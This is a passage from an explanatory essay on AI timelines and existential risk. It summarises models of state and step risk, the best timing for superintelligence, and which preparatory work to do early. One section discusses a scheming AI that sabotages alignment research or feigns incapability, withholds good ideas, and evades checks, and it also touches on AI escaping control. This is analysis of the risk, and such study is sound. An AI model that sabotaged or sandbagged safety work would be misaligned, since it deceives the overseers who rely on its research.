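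Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that developers will also struggle to judge AI work in other sciences and in parts of capabilities research, which will slow those fields and give companies a commercial reason to solve the problem, although in an intelligence explosion the solution might come too late. He also suggests first automating the safety research that is easy to judge, then using those automated researchers to test ways of judging the rest. Oversight could also improve in some respects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that AI systems leave extensive logs and that people can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human researchers.

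### Help from systems that nobody yet trusts

In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can already use safely helps them make the next generation safe, assess its risks and hold back development when necessary. The aim is for the second loop to outpace or restrain the first. AI could also help with computer security and defences against pandemics, but Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use.

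He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety work but not capable enough to overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. He isn't sure that this period will come or that it would last. One reason to expect it is that an AI system able to escape control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, so somebody would probably have an AI that good at alignment research before anyone lost control. But if AI research were going ten times faster, a period that would last two years at today's pace would end in about ten weeks.

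Carlsmith also argues that building an AI system that can safely do expert alignment research should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and is probably much easier. If so, human researchers could aim to build the research system first and then use it to help make a superintelligence safe.

Some people doubt that even the easier target can be reached. Carlsmith attributes the most pessimistic view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. As he understands them, they think AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until there is radical progress on alignment, and that ordinary human researchers cannot make that progress either. They think it would take people with enhanced abilities, and probably a long worldwide pause in AI development to work out how to enhance them.

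This view is partly circular, because a developer would need AI systems to do the research that solves alignment but couldn't trust them to do it until alignment was solved. A scheming system might sabotage safety research, or pretend to be incapable of it, while working properly on capabilities. In the two-stream example, that would lower *s*₂ and leave *s*₁ unchanged.

When people can check the results, they don't have to trust the researcher. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. However, checks that catch accidental mistakes might not catch deliberate ones, and no check on finished work would reveal a good idea that a system had withheld. The August study is a weak test of this problem because, as Chen and colleagues point out, its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

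Even with trustworthy AI researchers, some safety work would have to wait for slow experiments. In that study, each agent could make about 30 attempts in two days because training took only half an hour. Chen and colleagues think harder failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each attempt took a week, 30 attempts in a row would take about seven months. More agents could test more ideas at once, but they would still have to wait for the results before they could learn from them. This is why Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

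## Whether earlier arrival raises the total risk

If a dangerous AI system or pathogen arrives decades early, people face that danger sooner but may spend fewer years exposed to existing ones, such as nuclear war. Earlier arrival could therefore raise the total chance of a catastrophe, lower it, or change only its date.

### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, accumulates for as long as we remain in a vulnerable situation. A *step risk* comes with passing through one transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Bostrom compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where running does not reduce the danger.

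He then imagines a lever that speeds up all large-scale development, including technology and the economy, while people go on living and thinking at their usual pace. Pulling the lever shortens the time humanity spends in each vulnerable situation, so it reduces state risk, provided that a safer situation lies ahead. Its effect on a step risk depends on whether preparation speeds up too. If it does, people reach the transition sooner but just as ready. They reach it less ready if preparation depends on people thinking at their usual pace.

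Take the earlier example of a danger 40 years away at today's pace, which arrives after 6.7 years if research becomes ten times faster in three years' time. About 33 years of waiting disappear. If the background risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, skipping those years avoids a risk of

1 − 0.999^33 ≈ 3.2%.

Acceleration therefore lowers the total risk only if it adds less than about 3.2 percentage points to the risk of the transition itself. The margin is slightly smaller if the transition is already dangerous. If the transition carries a 10% risk at today's pace, acceleration raises the total risk once it pushes that 10% above 12.9%.

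This calculation assumes that the transition ends the background risk. A superintelligent AI that does what people want might do that, for example by helping governments avoid wars, but the first mirror bacterium would not. If the bacterium arrived 33 years early, people would face the danger from it during those years in addition to the same risk of nuclear war. For most of the dangers that AI might help to invent, earlier arrival does not reduce state risk.

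Many inventions also create a new state risk. Once someone can build a very dangerous pathogen, the risk continues until people have protection against it. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that governments start now on air filters and other defences that take 15 years to install. At today's pace of research, the pathogen is 40 years away, so the defences are ready 25 years early. With the speed-up, it arrives after 6.7 years, and people are exposed for the 8.3 years until the defences are ready. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% in each of those years, the total chance over the period is about 8%, compared with zero at today's pace.

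### How much risk there is in waiting

The case for speed is strongest for superintelligent AI, because it might reduce other risks. Whether that justifies speed depends on how dangerous it is to wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the risk that a year's delay removes with the risk it adds. McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would need about 50 years to bring that chance close to zero. On these guesses, each year of delay removes about one percentage point of risk from AI.

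McAleese estimates the risk added by waiting from figures in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, and gives the same figure for climate change and for other environmental damage. He puts natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000. Together, the state risks amount to roughly 0.003% a year, so a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese stresses that the one-point gain is a guess, but even if it were ten times too high, delay would still remove about 30 times as much risk as it added.

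Whether earlier arrival raises the total risk also depends on other step risks, the dangers of passing through other technological transitions. From Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other future technologies, McAleese calculates a combined risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligent AI came first and people could control it, it might help them through those transitions, whereas if it came last, they would have to survive them all without its help and then face the risk from AI too. But building it early would leave less time for alignment research, and that could cancel the benefit.

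Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than 0.1% a year, still far below the one-point reduction in risk that McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. But if AI systems short of superintelligence made the same discoveries in ten years, the other step risks would come to nearly 0.9% a year. Delaying superintelligence would then gain almost nothing, because the less capable systems would keep making discoveries during the delay. McAleese would prefer to slow all the dangerous technologies together, which avoids this problem but requires much more cooperation.

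Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the same two risks to find the best time to stop waiting. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it raises humanity's chance of surviving the transition by a larger percentage than that year's background risk. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Once the transition risk has fallen to 1%, another year would remove 0.1 percentage points of transition risk and add about as much background risk, so there is no reason to wait longer. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worries that it would be rational for selfish decision-makers who value their own survival to accept even more risk.

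The background risk could be much higher than Ord's figures. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks low compared with the step risk from AI, and concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad for humanity because it would bring AI sooner. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's discussion of that chapter, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect something like 10^22 stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation. So there must be at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads across space that almost nobody gets past. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something is very likely to stop us. It probably isn't a runaway AI, since an AI that spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. On this argument, the unknown dangers that come before AI are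 a greater threat than AI itself.

The argument is ingenious but gives little guidance about dates. The hard step may be in the past, for instance the origin of life, in which case the silence is no reason to expect a disaster. An AI might also destroy its makers and never leave their planet. Even if the objection is right, the unknown danger might be a technology, and faster research would bring it closer.

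### Growth and spending on safety

Economists have a further reason to think that speed could lower the total risk. Richer societies can afford more protection, and they may want more of it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) build this into a model of how technology affects survival. They start with the hazard rate δ (delta), the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, and add it up over all future time to get the cumulative risk *X*:

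*X* = ∫ δ *dt*, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is *e*^(−*X*).

In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The time humanity spends at each level is shorter when technology advances faster, so the sum can be rewritten as

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / (*dA*/*dt*) *dA*.

A faster pace makes the denominator larger and *X* smaller. Suppose that humanity has to get through a stage of technology that carries a risk of 0.5% a year and lasts 40 years at today's pace. That stage adds 0.2 to *X*, which means an 18% chance of catastrophe. At ten times the pace, the stage lasts four years and the chance falls to 2%. The yearly risk still jumps when the stage begins, and it begins sooner, so growth looks dangerous over the next few years. Stopping technological progress would be worse in the long run, because the hazard rate would stay constant, and any constant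 risk above zero eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain.

In this version, every risk is a state risk, which people can reduce only by leaving the dangerous state sooner. In the next version, society can give up some consumption to buy safety. As people become richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share on safety. Expected growth also encourages this spending, because a richer future is more worth protecting. Risk could then rise while societies are inventive but fairly poor, and fall once they are rich. In an earlier paper (2020), Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is now in a "time of perils" of this kind, able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use.

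The result depends on policymakers making the best trade-off between consumption and safety at every moment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy follows a fixed schedule instead. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + *t*)². If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, *X* is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, *X* is infinite and the chance is zero. After 99 years, policy has cut the hazard 10,000-fold in both cases. But technology has grown tenfold on the slower path, leaving a yearly risk of 0.1%, and a thousandfold on the faster one, leaving a yearly risk of 10%.

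Real policy lies between these extremes. Governments do respond to new dangers, so the fixed calendar is too pessimistic. But the optimistic version assumes a planner who responds at once, while treaties take years to negotiate and factories take years to build. A society that became rich in a sudden burst of growth might want far more protection than it could get in time. Some governments may also never choose the best trade-off, however long they have. On this point, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the opposing view of the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend much less on preventing catastrophes than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify.

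Step risks need a different equation, because they come from the act of developing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on how fast technology advances:

δ = (*dA*/*dt*)^ζ × *f*(*A*, *x*),

where *x* stands for policy, *f* for how dangerous each discovery is, and the exponent ζ (zeta) for how much the pace matters. If ζ is 1, each discovery carries the same risk whenever it happens, and speed by itself makes no difference. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in his models of growth and catastrophe. If ζ is above 1, discoveries are more dangerous when they come close together. Making research *s* times faster then multiplies the cumulative risk by *s*^(ζ − 1), if policy is the same at each level of technology. With ζ at 1.5, a tenfold speed-up would turn a 5% risk into about 15%.

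Nobody has measured ζ. It could easily exceed 1 during an intelligence explosion, because the same few people would have to judge many new systems at once, and a mistake with one might not be noticed until several more were in use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that even then, the prospect of faster growth could lead policymakers to spend enough more on safety to lower the total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that someone who cares only about reducing existential risk should still prefer faster AI development if three conditions hold. First, AI has to speed up technology across the board. Second, risk has to depend mainly on the level of technology, or rise not much more than proportionally with the pace of progress. Third, policymakers have to strike the best balance between consumption and safety. The third condition is the least believable when progress is very fast. They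 add that their argument has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or on whether they should slow particular kinds of AI development.

### Whether a safe period follows

These arguments for speed all suppose that humanity is heading somewhere safer. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts it. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), he examines a common pair of beliefs, that existential risk is high this century and that humanity nevertheless has an enormous future to protect. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive only

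(1 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 4

more centuries on average. A future of millions of years is likely only if the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk weak, including Aschenbrenner's idea that rich societies will pay for safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, which fits climate change quite well, whereas the risks that worry people most, from AI and engineered pathogens, come from advances in technology. Consuming less can cut a country's emissions, but it does little to stop a small group from using an existing discovery. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Thorstad when they remark that the idea of a time of perils has received surprisingly little defence given its importance, and their model is partly an attempt to provide one.

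If Thorstad is right, much of the case for speed disappears. In the growth model, *X* is infinite when the risk never falls far enough, so humanity's long-run chance of survival is zero however quickly it passes through one dangerous stage. Earlier arrival could still bring the catastrophe closer. Suppose that a transition adds no risk of its own but permanently raises the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.3%. The total risk over the next 40 years is 3.9% if the transition happens at the end of that period and 10.1% if it happens after 6.7 years.

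The usual answer, which McAleese assumes, is that a superintelligent AI under human control could keep every other risk low. It might, but only if many people and governments let it, and nobody knows whether they would.

### People now alive and people not yet born

Besides affecting humanity's chance of survival, faster research could benefit people alive today, above all by curing diseases that will otherwise kill them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. At an illustrative 1% a year, the chance of extinction would be almost 10% over ten years and 33% over forty.

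*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises Jones's finding that the best length of time to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people who are already rich gain little from becoming twice as rich, they soon have no reason to keep accepting the risk. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the risk worth accepting becomes much larger, because people would be weighing a chance of death against a longer life. Jones's earlier *Life and Growth* (2016) found that as people become richer, it can be best to restrain growth or redirect invention towards saving lives. The preference for safety that makes growth protective in Aschenbrenner's model can therefore also be a reason to slow down.

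Bostrom's own paper is about the interests of people now alive, and leaves future generations out on purpose. He compares superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. He also assumes that medicine developed with superintelligent AI would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching such an AI now and never launching it, a launch that kills everyone with probability *p* raises life expectancy when

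(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *p* is below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The limit is so high because the assumed gain is enormous. Bostrom lists it under "Acceptable AI-risk", but it is only the point where a launch stops raising life expectancy under these assumptions. He notes that *p* could also stand for the fraction of people who die. In that case, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would still pass the test, since 4% of 1,400 years is 56 years, which is more than 40. Few people would accept that on behalf of everyone else, so average life expectancy cannot be the only thing that matters. Bostrom's later versions give less weight to each further year of an already long life, which makes the best choice somewhat more cautious.

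Usually the choice is about when to launch. Let *p*₀ be the risk of a launch today, *q* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the present death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Bostrom finds that the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*q*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *q*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. The table uses safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (*q* = 0.105). The middle column gives the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For comparison, the last column applies Binder's rule for somebody who cares only whether humanity survives, with a background risk of extinction of 0.1% a year.

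| Risk if launched today | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 42 years |

The two columns differ because they count different harms from waiting. Each year of delay means that 2.5% of people now alive die before they can benefit, and it carries a 0.1% chance of human extinction, a figure 25 times smaller. If the launch risk is 50% today, people now alive would do best to launch once the risk had fallen to about 19%. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would wait until it was below 1%.

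The last column is roughly the answer of people who count future generations, which Bostrom once argued for himself. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people could live later. He had planned to include an analysis from this point of view in his 2026 paper, but left it out because the paper was already long. He warns that other important factors would need to be considered before anyone could say which date is best overall.

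In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, although its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so caring about people now alive doesn't commit anyone to speed. Whether it leads someone to favour speed also depends on how likely they think the launch of superintelligence is to fail and how quickly they expect safety to improve.

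Even people now alive have different interests in the timing. The old and the seriously ill have less time to wait for a safer launch, and those whose lives are miserable have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

### Speeding up first and pausing later

The rate of safety progress will probably change over time. Bostrom expects it to jump once an AI system ready for launch exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his cases, the system is five years away, and until then safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for the following year. After that, progress is slow again.

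If the risk of a launch today is 50%, people now alive do best to skip the five years, if they can, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But skipping those years also means losing the safety work that would have been done in them, so the risk at launch is about 26% instead of about 20%. Earlier arrival therefore raises the risk of extinction in this case, but the plan is still better for people now alive because fewer of them die of other causes first. If the risk of a launch today is 80%, the best plan is to use all five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

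This result depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress. If researchers could not trust the new system's help, or could not check its results quickly, the pause would achieve less and the skipped years would be a greater loss. Competition might also make the pause impossible, and anyone who had sped up expecting to pause would then launch at the full 50% risk.

Tests can improve the decision about when to launch. Bostrom considers decision-makers who don't know how dangerous the system is but test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. In the case with five years of earlier work, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Tests help only if the decision-makers are willing to wait when the system fails one.

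Other dangers that AI brings forward would make such a pause more dangerous. In one of Bostrom's cases, where a system is ready today and launching it carries an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years. That would fall to 2.6 years if new weapons or wars doubled the death rate in the meantime. It would rise to 18 years if medicine had already brought death rates down to those of healthy 20-year-olds, because people could wait for a safer system and still expect to be alive when it came.

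## Which work to do now and which to leave for later

Some preparation will turn out to be wasted because AI could soon have done the same work with a fraction of the effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds a year, and in four years AI lets it test a million a year. The AI could then repeat those four years of work in less than two days. The early work might still help patients who fall ill before the AI arrives, but soon afterwards it would hardly matter.

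The same reasoning favours *deferral*, which means leaving a problem for later, more capable AI systems to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that deferral often makes sense, but they argue against its most sweeping version, in which people would prepare only for the alignment of superintelligent AI. On that view, a misaligned AI would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while one that does what people want could solve the remaining problems.

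People can leave a task until useful AI arrives only if they will still be in a position to do it then, and could finish it with the AI's help before the danger comes.

### Problems that cannot wait

Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. Suppose a group uses moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Superintelligent AI might later be clever enough to restore the balance of power, but by then the group would control that AI. AI might also become good at spreading false beliefs before it can help people govern such persuasion. Sometimes people can postpone the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time, so that people could first use superintelligent advisers to work out how to share space.

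Other problems will come late, but the chance to influence them comes well before that. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones countries build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. AI researchers also have influence now that they will probably lose. If enough of them refused to work for companies that crossed agreed limits, those companies would struggle to replace them. Once AI does their research, a refusal would have little effect on the companies.

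Long lead times are another reason to start early, as the figures for treaties and factories showed.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. The United States and China could each promise that, if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning might well prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a gamble on all of them, since a fifth of a vastly richer world would be enormous. The favourite would also gain from certainty. After the race, the winner would have much less reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make the winner keep a promise it could break without punishment, although AI might help.

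Work done now can change when AI help arrives, what kind of help it is and who gets it. A team that collects good data on airborne viruses could let developers train a useful model sooner, and during a fast acceleration even a few months could make a great difference. Developers are also deciding how AI advisers should behave, for example whether they should flatter a politician or challenge him, and what they should do if a president gives an order that may break the constitution. Rules on who can use the best models will determine whether anyone outside a few companies and government offices gets such advice.

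These exceptions cover most of the problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss, because almost any project involves some slow step or some precedent. This makes the exceptions less useful for choosing between tasks. They are reasons to start a piece of work, but they don't determine how many resources to put into it.

### The case of nanotechnology

MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly defer work on nanotechnology and on technology for shaping people's preferences. They expect both to come late in the acceleration, after AI has become very capable.

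"Late" could still mean soon after useful AI arrives. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up that starts in three years, a weapon 40 years away at today's pace arrives after 6.7 years. If AI becomes useful for preparation when the speed-up starts, that leaves only 3.7 years to prepare with its help. The time to prepare would be 7.7 years if the weapon were 80 years away at today's pace, or 13.7 years if it were 40 years away but 30% of the research went no faster than now.

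Calculations and designs can reasonably wait, because AI might complete them in weeks. Waiting is riskier for an inspection treaty that would take five years even with AI's help. Officials would also be busy with other dangers in the same few years, so they would have little time to learn a subject that hardly anyone had studied. It seems sensible to pay a few people now to understand nanotechnology, even though the technology may prove impossible. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want at least some people to develop this expertise, because nanotechnology could affect other problems.

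### Dividing effort when the date is uncertain

These calculations assume a known date. For cases where the date is unknown, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that, other things being equal, people should give extra weight to risks that might come early. Only people working now can help with a danger that comes early, whereas many others will have had time to work on one that comes late.

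In his model, the value of a little extra work on a problem *X* is

*v*(*X*) = *p*(*X*) × *n*(*X*) / *r*(*X*).

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total work done before a solution is needed. The formula divides by *r* because the problem's difficulty is unknown. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a million. When the uncertainty is that wide, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of success, so an extra year of work adds less when the total is already large.

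Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of coming in ten years and an 80% chance of coming in forty. Researchers will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work by the early date, or 10,000 by the late one, and each doubling of that total adds five percentage points to the chance of success. A funder can pay for 100 more researcher-years aimed at one date or the other. Aimed at the early date, they raise the total by 10% and the chance of success by 0.69 points, which becomes 0.14 points when multiplied by the 20% chance that the danger comes then. Aimed at the late date, they raise the total by 1% and the chance of success by 0.07 points, which becomes 0.06 points when multiplied by 80%. Work aimed at the early date is therefore worth more than twice as much, even though that date is a quarter as likely.

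Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate each term, comparing human-level AI within 20 years with human-level AI 20 to 70 years away. Their median answers were that human-level AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the early period as in the later one, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI. But the answers varied so much that combining the lowest answer to every question gives a ratio of about 0.1, while combining the highest gives about 150.

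The model also assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt tried the opposite extreme, in which a field grows exponentially and a 1% increase in the work done so far remains a 1% increase permanently. In this version, only the probabilities and the amount of past work matter. His colleagues' median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. The value of work on the early problem relative to the later one is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later problem worth about 1.5 times as much. He expects the truth to lie between the two versions, and tentatively concludes that early AI deserved more attention than it was getting.

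His "early" period ends in 2035, and many forecasts now give earlier dates than they did when he wrote. If both periods were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, the ratios would be 15 and 3, so both versions would favour work on early AI.

Automated research complicates this. In the funder's example, suppose AI adds 100,000 researcher-years of safety work shortly before the danger arrives, whichever date is right. The funder's 100 researcher-years then add only about 0.1% to the total. Because the totals for the two dates are nearly equal, work aimed at the more likely date is worth almost four times as much. The drug-search argument makes the same point without an equation. This reasoning applies only to work that AI can do. If the missing piece is a ratified treaty or a trained inspector, the extra AI labour adds little to *r*, and early human work keeps its value.

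### Kinds of work that gain from an early start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked which kinds of work lose value with time. He started from what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly. Somebody might spend ten years making self-improving AI safe, then learn that another danger mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

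Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. A degree is worth more early in a career because the graduate has longer to use it. An hour spent recruiting people could bring a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought that building skills, recruiting people or changing a field's direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also mentioned research in which each stage depends on the one before, but he was least sure how many years of head start this justifies.

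This doesn't rule out early technical research. Some of it may show whether a risk is real, or attract far more researchers by persuading academics that the subject is respectable. Ord would choose early research mainly for effects like these.

His advice depended on having a lot of time. Based on a survey of experts, he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. A group that grows by 25% a year reaches about nine times its original size in ten years, but only 1.6 times in two. So as the expected date gets closer, direct work becomes more useful relative to recruiting.

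The same reasoning applies to money, since a donor can invest it and pay for more research later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes the risk that AI arrives before the donor has spent enough. At a 5% return, a million dollars becomes about $1.63 million in ten years. If money is useless after the danger arrives, and each dollar otherwise does equal good, saving is better only if the chance that the danger arrives within ten years is below 39%. A more detailed model, Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concludes that people worried about advanced AI should probably be spending more now.

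### Whether to bet on early arrival

People who work on AI risk often plan mainly for "short timelines", in which transformative AI arrives within a few years. They argue that this case is the most dangerous and that few others are preparing for it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that this reasoning omits half of what should be weighed.

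The note compares three dates by which AI might be doing all AI research, the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For somebody trying to prevent an AI takeover, the good done at each date is

reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover.

The usual argument for focusing on short timelines is based only on reducing risk. MacAskill and Taylor each also estimated the value of the future, measured as the chance of a nearly ideal outcome. Taylor's estimate is 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. They think a very sudden acceleration in 2027 would make it easier for a tiny group to take all the power. Both estimates are lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expect China to have a better chance of leading by then and think power would be more likely to end up in a few hands if it did.

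On these figures, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 should focus on 2027 instead only if she could cut the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI came then. This assumes the two dates are equally likely. If she thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, she would need a cut of 2.6 to 3.1 points.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once have enough extra influence in the early case to justify focusing on it. For donors, they lean towards focusing on 2035, because even tens of billions of dollars cannot quickly produce trained staff and new organisations. For other problems, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, they tentatively favour 2045. That work is useful only if there is no AI takeover, which they think is less likely if society has longer to prepare.

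MacAskill and Taylor describe several of the numbers as guesses they cannot fully explain, and say that on another day they might have ranked 2027 first. Taylor's estimates are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, largely because they disagree about how likely people with good enough values are to hold power. But the reasons for multiplying the two quantities do not depend on any of these figures.

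Ord makes a related case in his March 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he thinks other people should be similarly uncertain. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have had without this risk. If it would otherwise have been several times better than the alternatives, it is still the best choice. Ord thinks that governments should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that specialists in AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

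The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in an online discussion of *Broad Timelines*. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years at about 50%. If that automation is the deadline, the book loses half its value. He also argued that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. This seems right for safety tests and emergency plans. It is less convincing for work such as persuading school pupils to study AI safety, which nobody would choose if they expected AI soon, but which could matter a great deal by 2045.

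Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* pointed out that many people study problems other than alignment as if there were decades left, and that hardly any of their reports explain how anyone would solve the problem if there were only a few years. A research programme on the rights of digital minds, for instance, could be excellent and still finish too late.

### Four tasks

The table applies these ideas to four tasks, using the danger that arrives after 6.7 years. The lead times are invented. In this example, AI does design, analysis and writing ten times faster from the third year, but construction, trials with foreign inspectors and teaching take as long as they do now.

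| Task | Years of work AI can speed up | Years of work it cannot | Finished if started now | Finished if left until AI can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment experiment | 1 | 0 | year 1 | year 3.1 |
| Treaty verification method | 2 | 4 | year 6 | year 7.2 |
| Vaccine factory | 1 | 4 | year 5 | year 7.1 |
| Training of officials | 1 | 2 | year 3 | year 5.1 |

If people wait for AI, the verification method comes six months too late and the factory about five. If 30% of the dangerous research doesn't speed up, the danger arrives after 16.7 years and all four tasks could wait. A planner who doesn't know which case applies has to consider what an early start would cost and how useful the result would be if the danger came late.

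Alignment experiments that run quickly and have a clear score are the easiest to defer, since AI agents have already beaten human researchers' ideas on some problems of this sort. Experiments on whether people can trust automated researchers are harder to defer. For example, a team could plant known errors in safety papers written by AI and count how many the reviewers find. A company needs that result before it starts relying on such papers, so that it has time to change its plans if the result is bad.

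A verification method lets each side check that the other is keeping an agreement. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to verify cuts to their nuclear bombers, somebody eventually thought of sawing the bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks such ideas come only after people have considered a problem for a long time. AI might find them faster, but each government would still need to be convinced that any method reveals no secrets and is hard to cheat. Nobody yet knows exactly what a treaty on AI would limit, so the best early work is on methods that could serve several possible treaties. Governments also have a reason to agree on inspections before one of them is far ahead, because the leader would have less to gain from accepting them.

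The factory has a long lead time too, but it is easier to build the wrong one. A plant that can make only one type of vaccine may be useless against the pathogen that eventually appears, and if nothing appears for 30 years, somebody has to pay for its upkeep. A flexible plant would reduce the first problem. A government could reduce the second by completing the design and permits now and delaying construction. In the example, it could wait 2.7 years to start building and still finish in time. By then it would know more about whether research was speeding up.

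Training officials costs little and would help at almost any date, but the benefits fade as officials change jobs. If 15% of trained officials leave each year, only about a third remain after 6.7 years. A course that runs every year would therefore be more useful than one large programme now, especially if it taught officials how to check an AI adviser's work, a skill they could still use when the models change. Delaying the training could also hold up the other tasks, since officials would have to approve the factory's permits and negotiate the inspections.

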